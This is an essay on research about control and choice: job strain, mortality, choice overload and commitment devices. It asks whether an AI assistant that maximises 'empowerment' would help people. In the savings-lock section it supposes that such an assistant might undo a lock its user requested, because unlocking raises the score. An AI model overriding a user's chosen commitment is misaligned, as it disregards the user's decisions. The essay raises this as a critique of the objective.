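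An occupational score avoids bias from unhappy workers giving gloomy answers, but it is crude, because two nurses receive the same score even if one has a controlling manager. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, a study of 1.6 million Danish employees, notes that such errors probably make the link look weaker than it is. The true effect could therefore be larger than 6%.

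Social position makes the link between low control at work and poor health look stronger than it is. *Psychosocial work exposures of the job strain model and cardiovascular mortality*, a French study that used occupational scores, adjusted for physical and chemical hazards at work, partly because these are much more common in lower-status jobs. Without that adjustment, the links between psychosocial work exposures and deaths from heart disease were stronger.

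The evidence on deaths from all causes is mixed too. According to *Trajectories of psychosocial working conditions and all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, research on the same French workers found higher mortality among men and women in low-control jobs. But *Associations between combinations of job demands and job control*, which followed 616,818 people who were working at ages 55 to 64, found that the odds of dying over the next 11 years rarely differed by more than 15% in either direction. Many people whose health had already suffered would have left work before that study began, so it may have missed some of the harm.

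### Feeling in control and living longer

Other studies ask people how much control they have over their lives in general. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 22,793 Americans, nearly all over 50, of whom 5,027 died within 12 years. Participants rated statements such as "I can do the things that I want to do". After adjustment for other differences, the quarter with the highest scores had a death rate 21% lower than the quarter with the lowest.

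Without any adjustment, the gap is much larger. Based on the deaths and years of follow-up that Li and colleagues report, about 18 per 1,000 people died each year in the top quarter and 41 in the bottom quarter, so the top quarter's death rate was 57% lower. Most of the apparent benefit disappears after adjusting for factors such as education, smoking and health, and measuring these factors better might shrink it further.

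Wealth could produce a link between control and survival even if control did nothing, because rich people can do more of what they want and also live longer. Li and colleagues adjusted for income only by asking whether people received social security, which in this age group mostly shows whether they have retired. Their list of adjustments for the 21% figure doesn't include age, although they also analysed age groups separately. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* had data on accumulated wealth and found that wealth and perceived control independently predicted mortality, which makes it less likely that money explains the whole link.

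Reverse causation is harder to deal with. Someone with failing lungs can do less of what they want and is also more likely to die soon, so illness would cause both the low score and the death. Li and colleagues adjusted for people's ratings of their own health, but people can be sicker than they think. In *Mastering the canvas of life*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data from the same American survey to examine how changes in 59 aspects of people's lives, including their physical health, predicted their later sense of control.

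Li and colleagues also compared people whose sense of control changed with people whose scores stayed the same. Mortality was 42% lower when scores rose and 81% higher when they fell. As ratios, these differences are about the same size (0.58 and 1.81, where 1 divided by 0.58 is 1.72), so they don't show that losing control does more harm than gaining it does good. Li and colleagues say this analysis confirms a causal link, but it is the comparison most exposed to reverse causation, since people often lose control of their lives in the years before they die.

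### Free countries and happy countries

In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer combined studies of anxiety, burnout and general mental health covering 420,599 people in 63 countries. They tested whether a country's wealth or its individualism better predicted wellbeing. Individualism is how far a culture values personal independence over loyalty to a group, and it was consistently the better predictor. Wealth seemed to matter mainly because richer countries are more individualist.

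Fischer and Boer treat individualism as a sign of how much autonomy people have. But individualism describes a culture's values, and people can value independence without having many options. Individualist countries also tend to have stable governments and low corruption, which could improve mental health for reasons other than autonomy. And a pattern across countries may not hold among individuals within a country. People in a free country might be less anxious because their neighbours can start businesses and criticise ministers, even if they never do so themselves.

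Changes within countries are somewhat better evidence, because a country's history and language stay much the same. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with good data. It tended to rise more where people increasingly felt free to choose how to live. However, these countries were often also becoming richer, more democratic and more tolerant. Another problem is that people rated their own freedom, so cheerfulness could raise both their freedom and happiness ratings and inflate the link, as in the capability surveys.

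### Whose choice helps

Experiments on motivation avoid most of these problems because researchers can decide at random who gets a choice. In 2008 Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Civey Robinson combined 41 studies in which some participants made a choice and others didn't. Having a choice increased people's interest in a task for its own sake by about 0.3 standard deviations, which means the average person with a choice was more interested than about 62% of people without one. Choice also increased effort and performance.

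The effect was larger in studies where each participant without a choice received what another participant had chosen. This precaution, the same as yoking the dogs, makes it unlikely that the effect arose only because people with a choice had better tasks. The effect was also larger for children than for adults.

The most effective choices were irrelevant to the task, such as which colour of pen to use. These choices can't have helped much by letting people find a better option. They may have helped because people felt treated as capable of deciding, or because the choices were easy to make. Two to four choices in a row worked better than a single choice or a longer series.

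Not everyone benefits from choosing personally. In 1999 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave anagrams to 105 children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, about half of them Asian American and half white. Some children picked the type of puzzle and the colour of the marker, some had the experimenter pick for them, and some were told that their mothers had picked. The white children solved the most anagrams, and played with them longest in their free time, when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen.

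A second experiment used a computer game for practising mathematics. White children again did best when they made small choices themselves, such as what to call their spaceship. Asian American children did best when they were told that their classmates had made the choices, but not when they were told that children at another school had made them.

The children were all from one part of California, and the researchers measured motivation on a short task rather than wellbeing. The result still poses a problem for an empowerment objective, which would always give the choice to the child.

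One reply comes from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who hold that people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing, even if somebody else suggested it. Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested this in 2003 in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, people had higher wellbeing when they followed their culture's practices out of agreement rather than pressure. This view fits the results from both groups of children quite well, since a child may be happy to make a mother's choice their own. But the view supports a different goal from empowerment, because the number of outcomes a person can bring about doesn't show whether they endorse what they are doing.

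### Actual control or the feeling of it

Few of these studies separate actual control from perceived control, but experiments by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer around 1970 bear on the difference. Glass and Singer played bursts of loud noise to volunteers and told some of them that they could stop it by pressing a button, but were asked to avoid doing so if possible. Most never pressed the button, so they heard the same noise as the volunteers without one. Afterwards, the volunteers with a button persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and found more errors when proofreading. An option can therefore do people some good even if they don't use it, provided they believe they have it.

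In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) found that the way people's sense of control developed predicted their emotional reactions to stress, even after adjusting statistically for how much control they actually had.

Research on rats separates having control from perceiving it more directly. In 2005 José Amat, Steven Maier and colleagues temporarily switched off part of the medial prefrontal cortex while rats learned to stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to do it, so they had real control, but later they were as passive as rats that had been given no control. In 2008 the researchers activated the same region during shocks that rats couldn't stop, and this protected the rats from becoming passive later. Nobody knows what a rat believes, but control seems to have helped only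 when the brain detected it, and a false signal of control seems to have helped just as much.

The table shows which kind of control each result supports.

| Evidence | What differed between people or animals | Kind of control it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable and inescapable shocks | Actual control | Actual, if the brain detects it |
| Noise with an unused button | Belief that one could stop the noise | Perceived |
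| Nursing-home talk and plants | Both kinds at once | Either, weakly |
| Students' visits | Control over visits, or knowing the schedule | Neither, since knowing was enough |
| Workers' own reports of job control | Mostly perceived control | Perceived, with some doubt about cause |
| Occupational scores for job strain | Roughly, actual control combined with demands | Actual, very weakly |
| Sense of control and mortality | Perceived control | Perceived, with serious doubt about cause |
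| Comparisons between countries | Individualist values, or a feeling of free choice | Perceived at most |
| Small choices and motivation | Actual control over trivial things | Probably perceived |
| Children's puzzles | Who they thought had chosen | Perceived, and only for some children |

A dummy button would have helped Glass and Singer's volunteers as much as a real one, as long as nobody pressed it. But in ordinary life, people do try to use the control they think they have. Someone who wrongly believes they can withdraw their savings at any time may feel secure for years, but will be in trouble when they need the money.

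## When does a larger choice make people worse off?

In the standard economic model, an extra option can't hurt anyone, because a person who doesn't want it can ignore it. Empowerment relies on the same assumption, since each new outcome a person can reliably bring about raises their empowerment score. Psychologists have tested the assumption by offering people small and large selections of the same kind of item. Some of these experiments found choice overload, in which a larger selection makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose anything.

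### Jams, essays and chocolates

In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who ran the experiments on children's puzzles, published the best-known studies of choice overload. In one, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale Californian supermarket. They left out common flavours such as strawberry so that shoppers couldn't just pick a favourite. Anyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off a jar.

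About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the display of 24 jams and 40% at the display of 6. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the larger. Since shoppers chose whether to stop, the larger display may have attracted more people who were only curious. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) therefore prefer to count purchases among everyone who walked past. By that measure, 12% of shoppers bought a jam when 6 were on display and 2% when 24 were.

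In another experiment, students on a psychology course could write an essay for extra credit, choosing from a list of either 6 or 30 topics. About 74% of those given 6 topics wrote one, compared with 60% of those given 30, and the essays from the shorter list were slightly better.

In the last experiment, people chose a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30, or were given one without a choice. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more than those who chose from 6, but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. People who had no choice gave the lowest ratings, averaging about 4.9. When offered a box of chocolates instead of cash for taking part, 12% of the people who chose from 30 accepted it, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6.

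### An average near zero

Other researchers had trouble getting the same results. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload, and Rainer Greifeneder found none with chocolates. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34.

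A meta-analysis of 63 conditions measured the effect of a larger menu in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating choice overload. The original jam and chocolate studies had large effects of 0.77 and 0.88. The average across all conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Most of this variation came from a few extreme studies, some finding that more options hurt people and others that they helped. Published papers reported 0.27 standard deviations more overload than unpublished ones, and newer studies found less than older ones, so journals probably favoured the surprising result. People who knew the products well or already had clear preferences tended to do better with more options.

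### When a long menu is hard to use

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found more support for the theory. Overload was more likely when the options were complex (for example, hard to compare), when the task was difficult (for example, because time was short), when people were unsure what they wanted, or when they mainly wanted to keep their effort low. After taking these conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect.

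The two reviews are compatible, because an average near zero can include both studies where more options helped and studies where they hurt. The table gives five pairs of results from Scheibehenne and colleagues' data. Positive numbers mean the larger menu was worse.

| Product | Menu sizes | Easier choice | Harder choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | One feature described: −0.12 | Six features: 0.81 |
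| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Four features described: −0.28 | Nine features: 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | Ideal chocolate in mind: −0.36 | No ideal in mind: 0.72 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |
| Coffee | 5 and 50 | Familiar with coffee: 0.09 | Less familiar: 0.64 |

These experiments were small, with only 21 people in each of the time-pressure conditions, and the researchers were looking for such differences. Scheibehenne's dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, tested several possible conditions in six laboratory experiments with 595 people, and most didn't explain when overload occurs. So the four conditions make overload more likely but don't guarantee it.

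The average also depends on which experiments psychologists chose to run. It would probably have been below zero if they had studied more people picking a favourite beer, and above zero if they had studied more people comparing insurance policies in a hurry. So it doesn't measure how often people face too many options in daily life.

Researchers also disagree about whether different measures of overload are interchangeable. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching to another option all measure overload equally well. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a model that better accounts for how results from the same paper or the same people are related. They found that overload varies substantially across six measures and the four conditions, and that the measures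 and conditions may interact. For example, time pressure might make people put off a decision without making them less happy with their eventual choice. An AI that learned to predict when users abandon a menu might therefore be bad at predicting when they regret their choice.

Satisfaction may also rise with the number of options up to a point and then fall. Most experiments compare only two menu sizes, so their results depend on where the peak is. Suppose an experiment compares 6 options with 24, and satisfaction falls equally fast on either side of the peak. If the peak is at 10 options, people will be happier with 6. If it is at 20, they will be happier with 24, and if it is at 15, the experiment will find no difference.

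Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the results conflict because satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, and the peak moves substantially from one situation to another. They show mathematically that the pattern in the published findings would be unlikely otherwise. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such a curve across all their studies and hadn't found one, but pooling studies with different peaks could hide it. An AI would then have to work out where the peak is for a particular person and decision, which takes the kind of knowledge about people that an empowerment objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

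### Overload that the usual test misses

Most experiments count overload only if fewer people choose something from the larger menu than from the smaller one. Dean and colleagues think this test is too strict. If 12% of shoppers buy from a table of 6 jams, each jam has roughly a 2% chance of appealing to a shopper. With 24 jams, about 38% of shoppers should find one they want, because 1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38. If only 20% bought one, the usual test would find no overload, even though nearly half of the expected buyers bought nothing.

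The 38% figure is probably too high, since someone who dislikes jam will dislike all 24. Dean and colleagues so also developed tests that don't need that assumption, and tried them on 1,832 people recruited online. Participants could take a sure $3.50 or choose an arithmetic sum written out in words and be paid its total. Everyone saw one menu with 12 sums and nine menus with one or two.

On average, people took the sure payment less often with 12 sums than with one or two, so the usual comparison would suggest that more options helped. But with 15 of the 78 possible menus of one or two sums, people took the sure payment significantly less often than with all 12. The new tests, which combined the evidence from all the menus, showed strong evidence of overload, with signs of it even when the number of sums went from one to two.

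Some short menus worked better than the long one, but most didn't. Giving people two options picked at random would usually have made them less likely to find something better than the sure payment.

de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, found overload again in a similar experiment with 621 people. They used menus with up to 20 sums and recorded the order in which people looked at them, which helps to explain why people give up.

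### Shops, pensions and messages

If choice overload were common, shops could sell more by offering fewer products. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that cutting the number of products sometimes increased sales, but in many cases reduced them or made no difference. However, overload is unlikely in these conditions, because shops usually cut the products that sell worst and regular customers know where to find what they like.

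In 2004 Iyengar, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang reported that American employees were less likely to join their company's pension plan when it offered more investment funds. Participation was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds. Companies that offer many funds may differ in other ways, so the extra funds may not be the cause. If they are, the harm is serious, because employees who don't join can lose their employer's contributions for years.

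In the largest experiment, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied how many products 1.6 million shoppers on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platforms saw in a message (*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*). According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the message went to people who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. It showed that product first, followed by up to three similar ones.

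Shoppers were most likely to buy something from the message when it showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. The decline was larger for expensive products and on weekdays. It was also larger for beauty products, electronics, food and drink than for clothes, which people may enjoy browsing.

If buying nothing counts as an outcome, a message with two products gives the shopper about 1.58 bits of empowerment, and a message with four gives 2.32. An AI that maximised empowerment over the message would therefore send the longer one. But shoppers could search the rest of the site whichever message they received, so the experiment changed what they had to look through first but hardly changed what they could buy. If the AI measured empowerment over the whole site, the two messages would score almost the same, although shoppers responded to them differently.

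Purchases are also a poor measure of wellbeing. A shopper who tires of comparing phones and keeps their old one may be better off, even though the seller loses a sale.

*Exploring Choice Overload in Related Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017) analysed 3.4 million recommendations to people looking for research papers. Readers were less likely to click on any one recommendation when they were shown more of them, which the paper presents as a sign that users might quickly feel overloaded. But a list of ten recommendations got twice as many clicks in total as a single recommendation. If readers want only a couple of papers, the click rate for each recommendation has to fall as the list gets longer, even if nobody is overloaded.

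### Too little choice

Most research on choice overload comes from rich countries, where shops are well stocked. In 2022, Elena Reutskaja, Nathan Cheek, Iyengar and Barry Schwartz published a broader survey of more than 7,000 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Participants were asked whether they had too much choice, too little or about the right amount in different parts of life. Having less choice than one wants is called choice deprivation.

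People generally felt they had too little choice more often than too much, with the United States as the main exception. Those who felt they had too little were also less satisfied with their choices than those who felt they had too much.

The survey measured feelings about choice, and someone who dislikes every option may complain of having too few when the problem is quality. A person with three bad schools nearby wants a good school more than a fourth bad one. The survey is still a useful correction to the jam study. An assistant that hid options from everyone to prevent overload would probably do more harm than good in places where people already have too few.

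### Why people give up

De Lara and Dean show that the most obvious explanation for overload, the time and effort it takes to look through options, isn't enough. Suppose each jam takes a minute to taste, and a shopper knows how good such jams tend to be. The best strategy is to keep tasting until one is good enough, and the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on how many jams are left. A longer table then only gives the shopper more chances to find a jam that meets it.

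Overload can occur if each additional jam is more tiring to taste than the last, because the shopper may stop before reaching a good one. It can also occur if shoppers decide in advance how many jams to taste, or if they judge the remaining jams by the ones they have tasted. In the last case, adding bad options can drive people away from good ones. Someone who tastes three dull jams may reasonably conclude that the rest are dull too and walk away, even if the fourth is excellent.

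Other theories predict that people won't start looking. They might find the thought of a long menu unpleasant, or suspect that a shop with a huge range stocks a lot of things that don't suit them. In either case, it shouldn't matter where the good options are on the list, because people who are put off never read it.

De Lara and Dean tested this by hiding the sums and having participants press a button to reveal them one at a time. Most of the overload came from people who began looking but stopped before they found anything better than the default. People were also more likely to keep the default when the first better option came later. Fatigue and learning both seem to have contributed. People stopped sooner when they had already revealed many sums, and when the sums they had seen suggested a poor menu. Overload was lower in a version where the sums on every menu came from the same known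 range, which left less to learn.

In the Alibaba experiment, by contrast, Long and colleagues attribute up to 64% of the fall in purchases to shoppers who never clicked on any product. The difference may be partly because the laboratory participants were there to earn money by looking at sums, whereas shoppers could do something else. Clicks also don't capture all searching. Someone who reads about four products in a message, gets tired and closes it would be counted as never having started.

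Comparing options takes effort beyond that of finding them. There are 15 possible pairs among 6 options and 276 among 24. Few people compare every pair, and many take the first option that is good enough. But the pencil experiment in the table suggests that comparison contributes to overload, because choosing among 30 pencils overloaded people only when they had six features to weigh up. Researchers can isolate the effect of comparison by keeping the number of options the same and changing how much there is to compare.

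Another cost is regret. Buturak and Evren (2017) model people who expect to regret a bad choice if something else on the menu would have been better, but who don't expect to regret sticking with the default. Suppose each jam is equally likely to be delicious, worth 10 points, or dull, worth nothing, and that keeping one's money is worth 3. If a shopper buys a dull jam when another on the table was delicious, the regret costs 5 points. With one jam on the table, buying it is worth 5 points on average, so the shopper buys. With four, there is a 7 in 16 chance that the chosen jam is dull and at least one of the others is delicious:

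$$5 - \frac{7}{16} \times 5 \approx 2.8$$

That is less than 3, so the shopper keeps the money. A researcher could test for regret by varying whether people find out what the other options were like. A longer menu should put people off less if they know they won't find out.

Large menus may also raise people's expectations. Someone choosing from 300 wallpapers may expect to find the perfect one and be disappointed by a wallpaper they would have been happy with in a smaller shop. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues include, people were about half a standard deviation less satisfied after choosing from 300 wallpapers than from 60. Researchers could separate the effect of expectations from the effort of choosing by asking people what they expect before they start, or by showing them menus of different sizes and then giving everyone the same wallpaper.

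Whether disappointment makes a life go worse depends on the theory of wellbeing. In a 2006 study, Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed university students looking for their first jobs. Those who tended to search for the best option instead of settling for a good one got starting salaries about 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search. Their search may have been a mistake if wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, but it may have been worthwhile on a theory that gives more weight to what people achieve.

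### Why ignoring options doesn't remove the cost

Dean and colleagues point out that some theories of limited attention cannot easily explain why people overloaded by a long menu don't simply look at a few options and ignore the rest.

A larger choice can make people worse off partly because ignoring options at random doesn't bring back the shorter menu. Suppose a shop has 6 jams and one of them suits a particular customer. If she tries all 6, she is certain to find it. If the shop mixes in 18 jams that don't suit her and she still tries only 6, her chance of finding the right one falls to 25%. To ignore the 18 added jams, she would need to know which ones they are, and finding out is the work she was trying to avoid. This is also why a few well-chosen small menus could beat the large one in Dean and colleagues' experiment, even though most small menus didn't.

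*Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) models a similar problem, in which a decision-maker must choose which options to explore and fears exploring the wrong ones. Having more options often makes the decision-maker more likely to give up without choosing. The analysis suggests that recommendations can help by reducing this fear.

Options that people ignore can also make them worse off. In the four-jam example, the shopper might regret missing a delicious jam even if she never tasted it. Other people may also know about the ignored options. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a charity from a short or a long list. Participants experienced overload when they knew they would have to justify their choice. It is harder for people to defend a choice of charity, school or surgeon to their families after admitting that they ignored most of the list.

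None of this affects empowerment as researchers usually calculate it. Going from 6 jams to 24 adds 2 bits, and going from 24 to 96 adds another 2. The calculation assumes that people can use every option without first having to find it, understand it and compare it with the others, so adding options never lowers the score.

An assistant could avoid much of this harm by keeping all 24 jams available and recommending the three its user is most likely to enjoy. To do that well, it would need to know what the user likes.

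## Why people sometimes choose to have fewer options

Even someone who chooses perfectly can have good reason to refuse an option. In such cases, having the option causes the trouble, so better recommendations wouldn't help. Choice overload is different, because a shopper who could compare 24 jams instantly and without mistakes would never suffer from it.

Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) collected reasons for preferring fewer options. He was arguing against the common assumption that people can ignore an option they don't want, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* explains. (Ronald Dworkin, who doubts that freedom in general has value, is a different person.)

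### Options that invite pressure

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain from being unable to make concessions. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman retells Schelling's example of a union leader whose members won't approve a pay cut.

Suppose management wants to cut pay by 5%, and a strike would hurt the workers as much as an 8% cut. If the workers' leader has the authority to accept a cut, management can insist on the full 5%, and he will agree because a strike would be worse. If he has no such authority, management has to choose between a strike and dropping its demand, and may well drop the demand. His authority could therefore cost the workers 5% of their pay, even though he uses it wisely.

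Gerald Dworkin gives the example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. The cashier worries that robbers will come because they know he would open it at gunpoint. Opening it would be the right decision at that point, so he isn't worried about choosing badly.

An empowering assistant would tend to give the cashier the combination, because he could then decide whether the safe is open or shut. He would still have that bit of empowerment during a robbery, since he could refuse to open the safe, and getting shot is a different outcome from handing over the money. A more careful calculation would include the chance of a robbery and the loss of all his options if he were killed. Over a long enough period, his empowerment score might be higher without the combination. But if robbers never hurt cashiers who cooperate, the robberies would hardly lower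 his score, however much they frightened him.

### Losing the default

An option can also harm someone when nobody pressures them. If you invite someone to dinner, they can come or refuse, but they can no longer be absent without having refused. Suppose being absent without an invitation is worth 10 to them, coming is worth 6, and refusing is worth 2 because it is awkward. Their best choice is to accept, but that leaves them worse off than if you hadn't invited them.

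In this example, the invitation replaces the old outcome with two new ones. The theorems about power that favour having more options don't apply, because they compare two positions where one offers everything the other does and more. The guest's empowerment over the evening still rises from zero bits to one.

Some options come with responsibility for the outcome. Pomona College describes Dworkin's example of prenatal testing. Before parents could test for conditions such as Down's syndrome and legally end a pregnancy, having a child with one of these conditions was a matter of luck. Once parents can choose, other people can ask them why they made the choice they did.

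Velleman makes a similar argument about assisted dying. He thinks that helping someone to die is sometimes justified, but he opposes a general right to it, and he assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose death by mistake. At present, other people take it for granted that a sick person goes on living. If the law let that person choose death, staying alive would also be a choice, and others could ask for the reasons behind it. A patient who depends on other people for care and company may fear that those people won't accept the reasons. Choosing death could then be the patient's best remaining option, even though it would have been better never to have had that option.

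He compares this to duelling. In a society obsessed with honour, a man who refuses a duel loses others' respect, so fighting may be rational for him. If the law can really remove the option of duelling, he keeps their respect without fighting.

The argument depends on how other people behave. Patients would have less to justify in a society that gladly supported people who need care. Some patients would be relieved to have the option. Velleman accepts that some would have reason to be, but doubts that any rule could identify them in advance. He also accepts that patients must be free to refuse treatment because doctors have no right to treat people against their will, even though this freedom gives some patients much the same unwanted choice.

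An assistant can't always avoid these harms by asking people which options they want, because the question can have much the same effect as the offer. Asking someone whether they would like a dinner invitation puts them in nearly the same position as inviting them. Asking a student whether they would like to be offered extra lessons may suggest that they are falling behind, just as offering the lessons may. Velleman concludes that people sometimes have to withhold an option without asking first. To do this well, an AI would need to understand what an offer means to the person receiving it, which empowerment calculations don't include.

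He also distinguishes two ways of valuing autonomy. One is to respect people's capacity to make decisions, which limits what others may do to them. The other is to try to give them as many effective options as possible. An empowerment objective takes the second approach, and someone who firmly believes in the first can reject that objective without contradiction.

### Salad without cake

People may also want to remove an option because it tempts them. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models a person who chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime, such as a vegetarian dish or a hamburger.

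Each dish *x* has two values. Its commitment value, *u*(*x*), is how good it would be as the only dish on the menu. Its temptation value, *v*(*x*), is how strongly the person craves it at lunchtime. The value of a menu *A* is:

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The person orders the dish with the highest total of *u* and *v*. The menu's value is the commitment value of that dish minus the effort of self-control. That effort equals how much more tempting the most tempting dish on the menu is than the dish the person orders.

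Suppose salad has a commitment value of 10 and a temptation value of 0, while cake has a commitment value of 4 and a temptation value of 3. With both on the menu, salad totals 10 and cake totals 7, so the diner orders salad. But resisting the cake subtracts 3, so the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A menu with only salad is worth 10, so the diner is better off without cake on the menu, even though they order salad either way.

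If a stronger craving raises cake's temptation value to 8, cake totals 12 and the diner orders it. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only cake.

| Menu | No temptation | Mild temptation | Strong temptation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 bits |
| Cake | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Salad and cake | 10, orders salad | 7, orders salad | 4, orders cake | 1 bit |

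An assistant that watched only what the diner ordered couldn't distinguish mild temptation from no temptation. It would have to watch which restaurants the diner chose. Even that could mislead it, because the theory assumes that people feel no temptation when they choose a menu, as Columbia University lecture notes on the model emphasise. Someone who starts craving cake on the way to lunch may pick the wrong restaurant.

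Removing the cake could also leave the diner with no lunch if the restaurant runs out of salad. Suppose going without lunch is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the salad will sell out, the salad-only menu is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and the menu with both is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. At 50%, the values are 5 and 5.5, so the diner should want the cake as a backup. The two menus are equally good when the chance is 3 in 7, or about 43%. To advise the diner, an AI would need to know how strong the craving is and how likely the salad is to sell out. Empowerment favours the larger menu whatever these numbers are.

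In the model, only the most tempting dish matters, so adding ten more equally tempting cakes would make no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might build up as the menu grows. They also contrast their model with an older one, in which a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. In the older model, removing the cake helps the morning self but harms the lunchtime self, so it is unclear whether the person is better off overall. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences stay the same, and removing the cake clearly makes the person better off.

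### Locking up savings

A commitment device is an arrangement people use to remove or penalise some of their own future options. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one at a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened the account couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies such as a death in the family. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its main attraction was the restriction on withdrawals.

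About 28% of those offered the account opened one, and most of them also bought a locked money box that only the bank could open. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in a group the bank did not contact. This difference was 81% of what clients had in the bank at the start.

The average includes many inactive accounts, since half never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. Some of the gain may also have come from the bank's encouragement to save. In a third group, the bank's staff visited clients and urged them to save in ordinary accounts. Compared with this group, clients assigned to the offer had no statistically significant average gain, though they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings.

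Temptation probably explains some of the demand. In the survey, some women preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in a month, but would wait for the larger sum when both payments were at least six months away. These women were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account. Clients also seemed content to have their savings locked. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 left their savings in.

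The lock may also have protected savings from relatives. Like the union leader, a woman who can't withdraw her money has a good reason to refuse when someone asks for it. In a follow-up, *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that the offer of a locked account led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

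An assistant that aims to empower people might well offer them a locked account, because the offer gives them another option. But once someone accepted, an assistant that recalculated their empowerment every morning would find that unlocking the account gave them more control, so it would have a reason to undo the lock they had asked for.

### Signing up to exercise more, or less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found little connection between people's self-control problems and their demand for commitment contracts, so asking for a commitment device doesn't show that a person needs one.

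In one experiment, 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more, so it makes sense only as a way to motivate oneself. Even so, 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16.

Participants could also choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the target, 27% to 34% chose the contract to go less. A few people might sensibly want to spend less time at the gym, but those who took a contract to go more were also more likely to take one to go less, and the two seem unlikely to serve the same person's plan. Carrera and colleagues think many participants misjudged what the contracts were worth. They also checked whether people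 had misread one contract as the other, and concluded that this wasn't the explanation.

The contracts increased attendance. People assigned an $80 reward for 12 visits went 3.5 more times over the four weeks. But the researchers estimate that those who chose contracts to go more lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. The estimated losses rely on a model of how people value exercise, so they are less certain than the attendance figures.

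Participants did have self-control problems. They overestimated how often they would go, and on average they valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, but this measure didn't predict who took the contracts. When the researchers told participants how often they had gone in the past, and that members tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer people wanted a contract to go more.

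Gym members who missed the target lost $80, while savers at the Philippine bank who stopped making deposits still owned the money in their accounts, although some couldn't withdraw it until they reached a target amount. An assistant that helps people restrict themselves should therefore probably prefer restrictions that do little harm if the plan fails.

### When no option is good

Some decisions are so painful that making them may leave people worse off, even if they choose well. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied decisions about whether to end an infant's life support. According to Medical Xpress (2009), they analysed 19 interviews with American and French parents whose babies had been in intensive care. The French system relied more on doctors to decide, while the American one gave parents more responsibility.

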